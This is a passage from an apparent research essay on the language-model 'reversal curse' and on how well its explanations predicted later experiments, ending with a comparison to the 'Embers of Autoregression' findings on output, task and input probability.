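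These two studies fill gaps in the experiment with invented celebrities. A commenter on the forum post suspected that the experiment showed a limit of fine-tuning, because the model had already learned that Daphne Barrington is nobody and fine-tuning had to overcome this. The commenter predicted that order would matter less, and perhaps not at all, if the facts were part of the original training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no such earlier learning and still failed, but the commenter's prediction was only about very strong models. The influence study covers ordinary pretrained models, but its results depend on approximations, and outsiders can't check them because the models are private.

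None of these groups seems to have set out to test a prediction about reversal. Two members of the reversal curse team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, discovered the effect while working on an earlier paper, *Taken out of context*, a study of what models can infer from their training data when the premises are not in the prompt. In one experiment, a model combined facts from two separate training documents and answered in German, but only if the training data included at least ten paraphrases of each fact.

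One of the team said in the forum comments that "three concurrent projects" had independently found the reversal curse in some form, and called it "a basic result once you start exploring this space". The other two were the influence study and work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues in David Krueger's group on whether models learn which kinds of definition are reliable. Several independent discoveries within a few months suggest that the effect is easy to find, but not that the discoverers expected it. Their other results would have given them reason to predict the opposite. Combining two documents, as a model can, is apparently harder than reversing one sentence. The influence study also found that larger models draw more on texts that share a meaning with the prompt, and less on texts that only share its words.

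The same author reported talking to a number of AI researchers before publication and said many were surprised. This is the closest thing to a survey of what experts expected before the result was public, but the author gives no count, and we don't know whether the researchers guessed the result before hearing it.

### What people said afterwards

Readers began reacting publicly within days of the paper's publication, and many said they were not surprised. Neel Nanda called the result "pretty unsurprising" from the perspective of someone who studies models' internal mechanisms. Another commenter recalled thinking it seemed pretty obvious from the title. In a blog post dated 18 October, jbetker was not very surprised either. On the linguistics blog Language Log, the first commenter on a post about the paper wrote on 27 September that the result was "not surprising to me".

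Their reasons differed, however. Nanda pointed to the one-way lookup table. jbetker argued that it isn't useful for a model to spend capacity on a name as rare as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's. The Language Log commenter thought that the models were showing "proper caution", because "is" often expresses membership of a group, as in "Socrates is a man", which doesn't reverse.

These reasons would have led to different predictions. If rarity were the obstacle, we would expect little difference between the two directions for invented celebrities, whose names and descriptions appear equally often in training. If caution were the obstacle, the models should also have hesitated over facts in the prompt. So a reader can sincerely find one result unsurprising for a reason that would have led them to predict the other results incorrectly.

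The two forum readers who would have expected models to succeed also wrote after the result, but hindsight bias makes people less likely to say they would have been wrong. Their statements are therefore somewhat better evidence than the claims of no surprise. They show that at least some interested readers could have gone wrong, but not what most people thought, because people choose whether to comment on a paper and those with a strong reaction are more likely to do so.

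A few commenters claimed to have seen the effect before. One had asked ChatGPT what work Ed Witten won a Fields Medal for in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal that year, it included him in the list. The commenter had found this confusing and was glad to learn that it was part of a wider pattern. Another wrote that they had noticed the problem "a while ago", without saying when or how. The Witten story is more informative because it shows how someone can run into the effect without drawing a general conclusion from it.

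One reader thought the most obvious set-up was to reverse the text during the original training, and asked why Berglund and colleagues hadn't tried it. Another agreed that this would work but thought it would sidestep the interesting question of why training on one order doesn't carry over to the other. An author replied that the team had been looking for a model that infers the reverse without ever seeing a document in that order. Being confident that reversing the text would work doesn't show that these readers expected the result, since someone could be sure that training on both orders would teach both without knowing that training on one would teach nothing about the other.

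### The comparison with people

Berglund and colleagues called their result surprising mainly because people seem to reverse facts without effort. They write in their introduction that anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer who the first woman in space was, and that this kind of generalisation is so basic that "it seems trivial". They add that a traditional knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, also works in both directions.

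A chatbot can reverse a fact given in its prompt, as a person would, which made it easy to expect that it could also reverse a fact learned in training. In the forum comments, an author said that one aim of the work was to distinguish these two abilities, and warned against assuming that models represent the world as people do just because they respond to many prompts as people would.

How easily people reverse facts is less certain than the introduction suggests. Berglund and colleagues did not test people, and the human studies they cite concern sequences, such as strings of digits. Reciting a sequence backwards, like the alphabet from Z to A, means reversing a whole list, while the reversal test requires recalling one half of a pair when given the other.

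Psychologists have also studied pairs, typically by having people learn pairs of words and then try to recall each word from its partner. Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that the link between two paired words is equally strong in both directions, which they called associative symmetry. Later experiments have often found recall to be about as good one way as the other. This supports the paper's claim about people. But someone studying a pair can silently repeat it in either order, so good recall in both directions doesn't prove that people could recall in reverse a pair they had learned in only one order.

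One of the paper's authors made a similar suggestion in the comments, calling it "highly speculative". On this view, people also learn in one direction. Someone who wants to remember that *casa* means "house" repeats the two words over and over, and so practises both orders. Counting down is easier than saying the alphabet backwards because people practise it. People would then mostly retain facts they have met, or repeated to themselves, in both orders. If this is right, people and models may differ less in how they store a fact than in what happens between learning it and being asked about it. A person can think the fact over and restate it in the other order, while ordinary fine-tuning gives the model only the sentences the experimenter wrote.

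Other evidence in the discussion is weaker. jbetker often finds it easy to picture a face from a name but hard to recall a name from a face, a familiar asymmetry but not a complete failure. A forum commenter claimed that children under about seven don't automatically infer "B is A" from "A is B", but the findings they described concern whether children understand that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change their number. An author also mentioned a paper by neuroscientists that might show a kind of reversal curse in animals, but had not yet read it. The published version of the reversal curse paper cites a 2023 study by van Kerkoerle and colleagues whose title describes "reversible symbolic reference" as possibly unique to the human brain. If so, people's ability to reverse is not a good reason to expect it from a learning system.

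A Language Log commenter recalled a dystopian novel of the early twentieth century in which an artificial brain knew that the Amazon was the longest river in South America but could not say which river was the longest there. A correction followed twenty minutes later. The river was the Nile, the novel was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), and the learner was a person taught during sleep. The commenter's first memory of the passage had changed to fit the news about language models. Huxley had still imagined the failure ninety years earlier, in a person who had absorbed a sentence without thinking about it.

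Forum readers also discussed how to test people fairly. One group would have to name Tom Cruise's mother and a different group Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, because anyone who had just heard the first question could easily answer the second. One commenter predicted that people would show the same asymmetry as the models because they associate the fact with the celebrity rather than the parent. Another predicted the opposite, because many people can recognise an unfamiliar name that they could never produce themselves. This commenter thought that more people might likewise be able to say who was born in Ulm than where Einstein was born.

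## Which later predictions did the explanation make, and did they hold?

Nobody seems to have predicted the reversal curse, but after its discovery, people used the left-to-right explanation to predict the results of other experiments. Berglund and colleagues opened the forum discussion on 23 September 2023, two days after posting their paper. In the comments, readers and members of the team said what they expected from training on reversed text, from models that read in both directions, and from facts learned in a model's original training. A later comment in the thread lists the first published results and describes the earlier speculations as "generally right".

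These predictions test the explanation better than the original result does, because nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. But a correct prediction is weak support if every rival explanation would have led to it too.

### Text written backwards

Several commenters, including one of the paper's authors, expected a left-to-right model to pass the reversal test if it was also trained on reversed text. One commenter said that everyone seemed to agree on this, but that somebody should check it anyway.

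The forecast that training on reversed text would help was not very risky. Reversed text puts the description before the name, so the loss includes a term for predicting the name from the description. People who blamed one-way storage, rare names or the training objective could all expect this to help. The forecast could still have failed because reversed text is so unlike ordinary English. For example, a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth with its words reversed contains "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to" and ends with "born was Cruise". A model that learns a fact from such text still has to use it to answer a question in ordinary English.

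In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of reversing text. In their simplest experiment, they paired invented entities and trained a model on every pair in the forward direction and on half of them in reverse as well. They then tested it on the missing reverse statements. The names were strings of code words such as "a12 a64", which let them vary the length of the names.

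| Training text | Names of two words | Names of three words | Names of five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| With text reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| With reversed text that keeps each name intact | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With reversed chunks of up to three words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.2% |

In 2023, another forum commenter had suggested reversing text word by word. That method nearly solved the task for two-word names but almost completely failed for five-word names. Golovneva and colleagues think the model learned the names back to front and struggled to put long ones back into order. When they reversed the sentence but kept each name in its normal order, the failure disappeared.

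The results were similar for the invented celebrities from the 2023 paper. After ordinary fine-tuning on name-first facts, a Llama-2 model with seven billion parameters named 0.0% of the people from their descriptions. Adding reversed text with names kept intact raised this to 89.7%, and reversing random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised it to 99.0%. When the facts put the description first, the reverse test asks for the description, and the two methods scored 6.0% and 70.0%. The scoring was more lenient than in 2023 because an answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens.

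The gain was much smaller for real people. The team trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, one on two trillion tokens of ordinary text and the other on one trillion tokens in both ordinary and reversed form. Given a parent, the ordinary model named the celebrity child on the first try 0.9% of the time and within ten tries 3.9% of the time. The model also trained on reversed text did so 3.6% and 10.4% of the time. Both models were too small to answer many questions about celebrities' families correctly in either direction, so the experiment shows that reversed text helps but can't show how much.

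In the forum discussion, the commenter who proposed reversing text in the original training also doubted that reversing half of it would have a large downside. Another comment included the prediction that no cure would bring large gains on benchmarks that weren't built to require reversal. Both predictions were about right. On nine standard benchmarks, the model trained on randomly reversed chunks averaged 48.8, compared with 49.4 for a model that used the same computing power to train on twice as much ordinary text. It scored 1.3 points higher than a model trained on the same ordinary text without the reversed copies.

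The main prediction held, but only when the reversed text kept the words within each name in their normal order, a condition the commenters had not stated. It remains unclear whether a model can learn from such text to reverse facts in general. In the main comparison on invented celebrities, the only model pretrained on reversed text was also fine-tuned on reversed text, so we can't tell whether it would have reversed a new fact stated in only one order.

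### Models that fill in blanks

In the forum comments, one of the team predicted that models like BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words, "likely do not suffer from the reversal curse". A footnote explained that such a model has to predict the missing word in "_ is B" as well as in "A is _". That reasoning makes this prediction a better test of the explanation than the forecast about reversed text. If models had failed because the names were rare, or because they avoided treating "is" as reversible, we would have no reason to expect blank-filling to help. However, part of the answer had already been published, since Kassner and colleagues found in 2020 that BERT reversed invented facts too readily.

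Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported the first direct test within months, in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. The test used GLM, a language model that can train either on next-token prediction or on filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned the same GLM models on the invented celebrities with each objective in turn. They also adapted Llama, an ordinary left-to-right model, so that in about half of the training steps it restored hidden tokens from the words on both sides. At test time, this model read from left to right as usual.

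| Model | Fine-tuning | Description from name (forward) | Name from description (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next token | 69.33% | 0.00% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Blank-filling | 72.00% | 88.00% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Next token | 72.00% | 0.00% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Blank-filling | 63.33% | 74.00% |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Next token | 67.33% | 0.00% |
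| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Half blank-filling | 69.67% | 68.33% |

This is strong evidence that the objective matters, because each pair of rows starts from the same pretrained network and uses the same facts. GLM's success can't be due only to its pretraining, since the same model scored zero after next-token fine-tuning.

Blank-filling did little for broader skills. Lv and colleagues trained Llama on ordinary school mathematics problems and tested it on versions that gave the answer and asked for one of the original quantities. Accuracy was 5.33% with next-token training and 6.53% with blank-filling. They also trained it on 100 short translations from Chinese to English and tested it from English to Chinese. It scored 51% before this training, 63% after next-token training and 69% after blank-filling. With only 100 test items, the difference between 63% and 69% could easily be chance.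 The rise from 51% to 63% with next-token training may reflect practice with the task's format, but it does not suggest that one-way training never helps in the reverse direction.

Other evidence on blank-filling was less favourable. Golovneva and colleagues, citing Allen-Zhu and Li, write that models like BERT had been shown not to escape the reversal curse. Kitouni and colleagues found in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) that using larger models, reversing tokens or simply letting a model attend in both directions did not reliably cure it.

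Kitouni and colleagues describe the failure in terms of probability. The joint probability of two pieces of text at fixed positions can be broken down, or factorized, in either order:

$$
P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)
$$

A left-to-right model that sees A before B learns P(A) and P(B | A), which mathematically determine P(B) and P(A | B). But a network that has learned to compute P(B | A) may still be unable to compute P(A | B). On this view, the model has learned only one factorization of the joint distribution, and the solution is to train it on many. One way is to vary how much of the text is hidden, from almost none to almost all.

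A short calculation shows why the amount could matter. BERT's usual procedure hides each token with a probability of 15%. For a name of five tokens, the chance of hiding the whole name at once is 0.15⁵, or about one in 13,000. In nearly every example that hides part of the name, the model can therefore use the rest of the name as a clue. If the hidden share r is instead drawn evenly from zero to one, the chance for a name of k tokens is

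$$
\int_0^1 r^k\,dr = \frac{1}{k+1}
$$

or one in six for five tokens. The model then gets regular practice at producing the whole name from the description. Rare practice can also add up over a long training run, so a fixed rate of 15% doesn't guarantee failure.

### Never hiding the name

Unlike next-token prediction, blank-filling lets the model use later words and requires it to predict A from B. The footnote in the 2023 forecast attributes the benefit of blank-filling to the second difference. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this in 2026 by letting models use later words but never having them fill in A.

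Their simplest data set contains 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own inverse. A forward fact has the form "A > B" and its reverse has the form "B < A", where each of the three symbols is one token. The model was trained on 19,800 facts in both orders and 200 only in the forward order, then tested on producing A for those 200. Two other data sets used ordinary words or names. One contained comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the other contained the celebrities invented in 2023.

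Researchers compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masked training. In the BERT method, the model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The other method kept a left-to-right model and the next-token loss, but placed a copy of each sentence with hidden tokens before the full sentence. If a question mark stands for the hidden token, a training example might be "? > B" followed by "A > B". B appears in the incomplete copy before the model predicts A, so the loss includes a term for A given B.

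| Data set | BERT method, accuracy in reverse | Left-to-right with masked copy, accuracy in reverse | Either method when A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense creatures | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction stayed near zero on all of them. This result is a little surprising for the three-token facts, because Wang and Sun's transformers learned to reverse facts about entities that were each represented by a single vector. Those transformers trained for three million steps, which may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

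The middle columns are not a fair comparison of the two masked methods. For the nonsense creatures and the celebrities, the BERT method used BERT-Large, while the other method used Gemma-3, which is much larger and differs in design and original training. The Gemma results are still informative because they come from a left-to-right model with a next-token loss. Rearranging the training text so that B comes before A is enough for such models to reverse facts.

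The column of zeros supports the footnote. When the experimenters never hid A, BERT could still see the whole sentence, including B, whenever it filled in another word, so seeing both sides was not enough. Having to write A was not enough either, because the left-to-right model could take it from the incomplete copy.

How much the zeros prove depends on whether the rule against hiding the source also applied to reversed sentences about other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues call A the source wherever it stands in a sentence, so taken literally, the rule did apply to them. The model would then never have been trained to answer a reverse question, and the ablation would have removed that whole skill along with the term for each tested fact. To separate the two effects, one could hide A for all the other facts and leave it visible only for those in the test.

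Hiding A was also not always enough. On the three-token facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues varied which tokens could be hidden. The left-to-right model had some success in every variant that sometimes hid A. The BERT-style model did not learn reliably when only A could be hidden, and worked consistently only in the variant that hid both A and B. They don't establish why, but if the footnote's reason were complete, hiding A alone should have worked.

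Another of their experiments shows that the problem isn't specific to reversal. They trained a BERT-style model on "A > B", hiding A or the relation but never B, and then asked it to complete "A > ?". The model scored 0%, even though the test ran in the forward direction and used the exact wording of the training text. It had learned to use B as a clue without learning to produce it. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen when developers fine-tune a chatbot and compute the loss only on its answers, since the model then isn't trained to produce the questions. They did not test this.

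Models that passed the reversal test after masked training seem to have learned more than a crude association between A and B. When the team gave them a false sentence to complete, such as "glon are more dangerous than ?", they never answered "femp", as a model with only a crude association would. Kassner and colleagues' BERT, by contrast, reversed nearly everything, perhaps because its training data included symmetric relations.

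This good behaviour doesn't mean that the models stored each fact as a single record. The classifier tested for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, it did no better than chance at telling such steps from steps to an unrelated fact, and in BERT it did no better than chance at telling them from steps to another fact with the same source. Masked training seems to have added a separate entry for the reverse direction, as we would expect if each prediction target trains its own one-way link. The forecast about BERT came true, but the model apparently didn't form the unified concept of a fact that many people had found lacking in left-to-right models.

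### Facts from the original training

The forum commenter who blamed fine-tuning expected order to matter less in very strong models when the facts were learned during pretraining. The team replied that they expected much the same failure if they trained a model from scratch on the invented celebrities. The left-to-right explanation supports the team's forecast, since pretraining and fine-tuning use the same objective.

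Golovneva and colleagues repeated an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each starting with the person's full name. From the start, the model trained on the biographies together with questions and answers about half the people. For the other half, the test gave all six biographical details and asked for the name. The model scored 0.0% with ordinary training and 99.0% when the training data also included reversed text that kept names intact. The team's prediction therefore held for models of this size.

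The commenter's forecast was about much stronger models, for which there is no equally clean test. Song lyrics offer a rough one, because people nearly always write the lines in the same order. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the American national anthem follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", and it answered correctly. When they asked which line comes before that answer, it named the wrong line. This is only one example, and many people would also have to sing the verse from the start to find the answer, but it suggests that strong models can fail to reverse even very famous text. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more training text won't remove the problem, because many facts are so rare that they appear in only one order however much text one collects.

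The commenter who blamed fine-tuning also reported that GPT-4 could usually name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if first asked to list celebrities and their mothers, and thought a more capable model could probably learn to do this without the hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash later learned to search the invented celebrities this way, although it needed sample chains of reasoning and its accuracy stayed low. This forecast depends on one-way storage as much as on the objective, because a model that can go only from A to B has to find A by trying candidates.

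The table lists the forecasts made in comments on the post of 23 September 2023.

| Forecast | Year of test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reversed text will cure the failure | 2024 | Held if names kept their normal word order |
| Models like BERT will escape, because they must fill in "_ is B" | 2023 and 2026 | Mostly held, and failed as expected when the model never had to fill in A |
| Order will matter less for facts from the original training, in very strong models | 2024 | Wrong for small models, with no controlled test of strong ones |
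| The celebrity facts will fail in much the same way in the original training | 2024 | Held for small models with similar facts |
| Reversing half the training text will cost little | 2024 | Held, with a loss of 0.6 points on benchmarks |
| A more capable model will learn to find the answer by listing candidates | 2026 | Partly held, after special training |

The forecasts about the original training are the most informative, because supporters of different explanations disagreed about them beforehand. Nobody in the thread seems to have expected the forecast about reversed text to fail, so it is the least informative.

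### The same blank in a different place

The forecast about blank-filling succeeded, but the explanation still has a gap. Training on "? is B" teaches a model to recover A when B is to the right of the blank, but the reversal test requires it to complete "B is ?", where B is to the left. Neither this training nor ordinary left-to-right training includes a loss term for that second prediction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore calls an explanation based only on the objective incomplete.

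Masked diffusion models generate text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order. Their training hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all. In a model of this kind with a single layer, the score of A at a blank includes a contribution from B of the form

$$
\alpha \, Y_{A,B}
$$

Y is a table of weights, and the entry Y_{A,B} measures how strongly the presence of B supports A as the answer. The factor α is the share of the blank's attention that goes to B's position. Many current models encode the distance between two tokens in a way that changes α but not Y. Training on "? is B" therefore raises Y_{A,B}, and the question "B is ?" uses the same entry with a different α.

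We can see the transfer in the dot product that measures how far a training step on one prediction shifts another. For the weights in Y that belong to B, it is

$$
\alpha\,\alpha'\,(p - e_A)\cdot(p' - e_A) > 0
$$

where p and p′ are the model's probabilities for every possible answer to "? is B" and "B is ?", and e_A is a list with a 1 for A and 0 for everything else. Both differences are negative for A and positive for every other answer. Every product of matching entries is therefore positive, and so is the sum. In a left-to-right model trained on "A is B", the same weights receive no update at all, because B isn't among the words the model reads when it makes its prediction.

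This proves only that the transfer has the right sign, and only for one part of the weights. It does not predict how accurate the model will become. The researchers therefore trained one-layer models on short sequences in which a lowercase letter always came somewhere before its capital, with meaningless filler around them. When tested on ten-token sequences with the capital first, the masked model recovered the lowercase letter 43.1% of the time. A comparable left-to-right model learned the forward direction almost perfectly but scored 0.00% in reverse.

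They then changed only the way the masked model encoded position.

| Position encoding | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each position, added to the token's own vector | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| Rotation that depends on the distance between tokens (RoPE) | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| Attention penalty that depends on distance (ALiBi) | 99.8% | 99.5% |

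All six models scored above 97% in the forward direction. They had the same objective and data, but their reverse accuracy on the ten-token sequences ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%. This fits the theory, because when a model adds a position vector to each token, the evidence B provides depends on B's position, so what the model learned with B on one side of the blank transfers less well to the other side. Someone who knew only the objective could have predicted that the masked model would beat the left-to-right one, but not by how much.

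BERT-Large also adds position vectors to its tokens and still scored 86.4% on the invented celebrities. But that model was far larger, and its training data included many other celebrity facts in both orders.

Larger diffusion models show the same advantage. The researchers fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA (eight billion parameters) and Dream (seven billion), on facts about parents and children in one order only. When tested in the reverse order, they scored between 43.7% and 54.0%, while three left-to-right models (two Qwen and one Llama) scored between 0.5% and 15.9%. The diffusion and left-to-right models differ in many ways besides their training objective, so Lv and colleagues' comparison within GLM is better evidence about the cause. As fine-tuning went on, LLaDA and Dream also assigned steadily higher probability to the right answer to the reverse question, although that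 question appeared in no training sentence.

### A narrower rule

By 2026, these experiments supported the rule that, for a model to reverse a fact, training must make it predict A from B at a point where it can't simply copy A. This rule fits most of the evidence and covers reversed text, blank-filling and the masked copy that worked for Gemma. It is more exact than the conclusion many readers drew in 2023, that left-to-right models cannot reverse what they learn.

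The explanation also covers a remedy that changes neither the training objective nor the order of the words. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues put training documents in a language model's prompt, where models reverse facts easily, and had the model draw inferences from them. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data made the fine-tuned model better at reversal. A forum commenter had guessed in 2023 that human brains might similarly expand a fact into logically related statements before memorizing it. The explanation predicts the improvement, because the added statements put B before A. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that a model can learn the reverse from the forward statement alone.

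However, meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. In the biography experiment, reversed text put the name after all the person's details, so the model was trained to predict the name from them. It could then recover the name from all six details or from a selection of three or four, but when the test gave only the birth date, accuracy was 0.0%. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the model had associated the name with all the details jointly. The date always came before the name in the reversed text, but the model had never been trained to predict a name from the date alone. "Given" in the rule therefore has to mean given roughly what the test will provide.

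Long answers are another exception. Lv and colleagues also trained models on facts with the description first and asked for the description given the name. Blank-filling should have helped, since the model had to restore missing parts of the description with the name visible. It raised the probability of the right description but hardly improved the answers. Lv and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate one person with many possible descriptions. Their method for Llama also hid each token with a probability of 15%, so it would hide a whole ten-token description only about once in 170 million examples. The model could usually predict a missing word from its neighbours, with little need for the name. Hiding tokens individually can't be the full explanation, because GLM hides whole stretches of text and failed on this task too.

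The condition isn't strictly necessary either. Wang and Sun's transformers reversed facts without being trained to predict A from B for the tested facts, as long as each entity had a single vector. The identity-bridge recipe got a pretrained Llama about halfway to reversing facts without a direct term for the reverse question. The rule predicts best for ordinary models, names of several tokens, and training data with no special additions. Predicting how well a remedy will work also requires knowing how the model encodes position, how much of the answer the training hides at once, and which clues it leaves visible.

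## How does the case compare with results where expectations were recorded first?

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) posted *Embers of Autoregression* on 24 September 2023, three days after Berglund and colleagues posted their paper. They reasoned from the training objective to new experiments, asking which tasks should be hard for a system trained to predict the next word of Internet text. They call this the teleological approach because it explains a system by the problem that shaped it, and it is close to Dennett's design stance. Their example from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and has to find them again. Such a bird should have a good spatial memory, and in experiments it does better than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on hidden seeds.

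### From next-word prediction to three hypotheses

The argument starts from Bayes's rule. Given an input x, a model should produce the most probable output y, and

$$
P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)
$$

The last factor is how common the output is as a piece of text, whatever came before it.

The paper's main example is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so P(x | y) should be 1 for that sentence and 0 for every other, and it shouldn't matter how common the sentence is. But a network's estimates are never perfect. In one test, GPT-4 wrote "changed" when the correct word was "chanted". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's estimate of P(x | y) was 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", and that "changed" was twenty times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying each estimate by how common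 the word is then favours the wrong word by 0.1 × 20 / 0.9, or about 2.2 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

The hypothesis about output probability is that models will be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, even if the task allows only one right answer. The hypothesis about task probability is that models will do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, because they have seen fewer examples. Models have also seen less of rare inputs, but networks often cope with new inputs that resemble familiar ones. The team therefore expected input probability to matter only sometimes, and less than output probability.

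### Ciphers, acronyms and birthdays

The 2023 paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which can be done with a simple procedure that works equally well for any words. For the tasks that used sentences, the team took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less likely set by replacing some words with odd but grammatical ones, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words in these altered sentences to make a very unlikely set. GPT-4 scored as follows.

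| What varied | Task | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Joining the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
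| Task | Computing 9/5 × x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit), or 7/5 × x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

Other ciphers of the same type gave strong evidence that accuracy depends on task probability. There are 25 possible shifts, and the most common in a large sample of web text are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13, but below 3% with each of the other 22, including 2% with a shift of 2. A model that had learned to count along the alphabet would not fail this way. The team could not explain why GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common in the sample.

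Sorting numbers served as a control for sorting words. Alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. When the order was reversed, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 48 points for words but only two points for numbers, from 82% to 80%, so a general difficulty with sorting backwards doesn't explain the drop for words.

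Encoding and decoding rot-13 are the same operation, because shifting a letter by thirteen twice returns the original letter. Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when decoding ordinary sentences and 21% when encoding them. This supports the idea that output probability matters more than input probability. The team also replaced one word in each likely sentence with an unlikely one, such as "chanted", and both models produced the likely sentence more often than the correct one.

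The evidence for an effect of input probability was weaker. GPT-4 showed no significant effect when it reversed word order, translated into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In counting, two of the four effects were in the opposite direction to the prediction. For example, GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, although emojis are rarer.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the journal PNAS, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the models tested. Output probability had a significant effect in the main set of tests, except that Gemini 1.0 scored zero on the cipher throughout and Claude 3 showed no clear effect on acronyms. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

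### How far were these forecasts?

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues wrote that for most experiments they first reasoned about why models are as they are, then predicted how models would behave, and then ran the test. The materials support this account, since nobody would encode shuffled nonsense in a cipher without already suspecting that the likelihood of a sentence mattered. But the team published the hypotheses and results together, and the main text of the 2024 article mentions no preregistration (a dated record of hypotheses and methods made before collecting the data). Readers therefore can't tell whether the team dropped other hypotheses.

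In at least one case, a result prompted the next test. The 2023 paper explains that input probability had shown only small effects, so the team looked for a task where it should have a large one and chose birthdays. Their reasoning was sound, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name. A model has to learn it from training data, which will contain more about famous people. But the team calls the result obvious to anyone who considers how language models work, so the prediction had little risk of being wrong. The main text of the 2024 article presents the birthday result as support for the analysis without mentioning that the team added the task after seeing weak effects elsewhere.

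The derivation also became neater between the two versions. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues used Bayes's rule to argue for output probability and gave separate reasons for the other two hypotheses, but in 2024 they derived all three from Bayes's rule. They also added a prediction that task probability would have a more reliable effect than input probability, a pattern the 2023 results had already shown. The three models added in 2024 provided a new test of this prediction, but for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it is closer to accommodating known results.

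The paper claims that some things are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. It counts any setting with the predicted difference as support, even if models succeed at both versions elsewhere. Perfect scores on both likely and unlikely sentences would therefore not have counted against it. The hypothesis about output probability does rule out a model that makes mistakes equally often on both, or more often on likely sentences. Equal error rates were a real possibility, since a model that had learned the procedure and occasionally slipped would produce them. The hypothesis doesn't specify how large the difference should be, so a fall from 51% to 13% and a fall from 76% to 67% both confirm it.

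The hypothesis about input probability rules out much less, because the effect need only appear "sometimes". The team counted the shortage of significant effects as consistent with it. They treated another unexpected result similarly. As they had predicted, GPT-4 computed 9/5 × x + 32 more accurately when the prompt mentioned temperature conversion. It also improved when the prompt began with an uninformative sentence about returning an answer based on an input. They had no explanation for this, but took it as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording.

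The output hypothesis does better than the left-to-right explanation of the reversal curse when we ask whether each could also have explained the opposite result. If models had been more accurate on unlikely sentences, the output hypothesis would have needed a new assumption, perhaps that models take more care over surprising text, and nothing about next-word prediction suggests that. If accuracy had not differed, the result would have been easier to explain, since the models might have learned the procedure.

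The team also knew of similar failures. The 2023 paper cites Razeghi and colleagues, who found in 2022 that models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training text, and McKenzie and colleagues, who found that models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often correct it. The general pattern was therefore partly known, and the stronger predictions were about new cases, such as models failing at a shift of 2 but succeeding at 1 and 3.

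### Would the same reasoning have led to the reversal curse?

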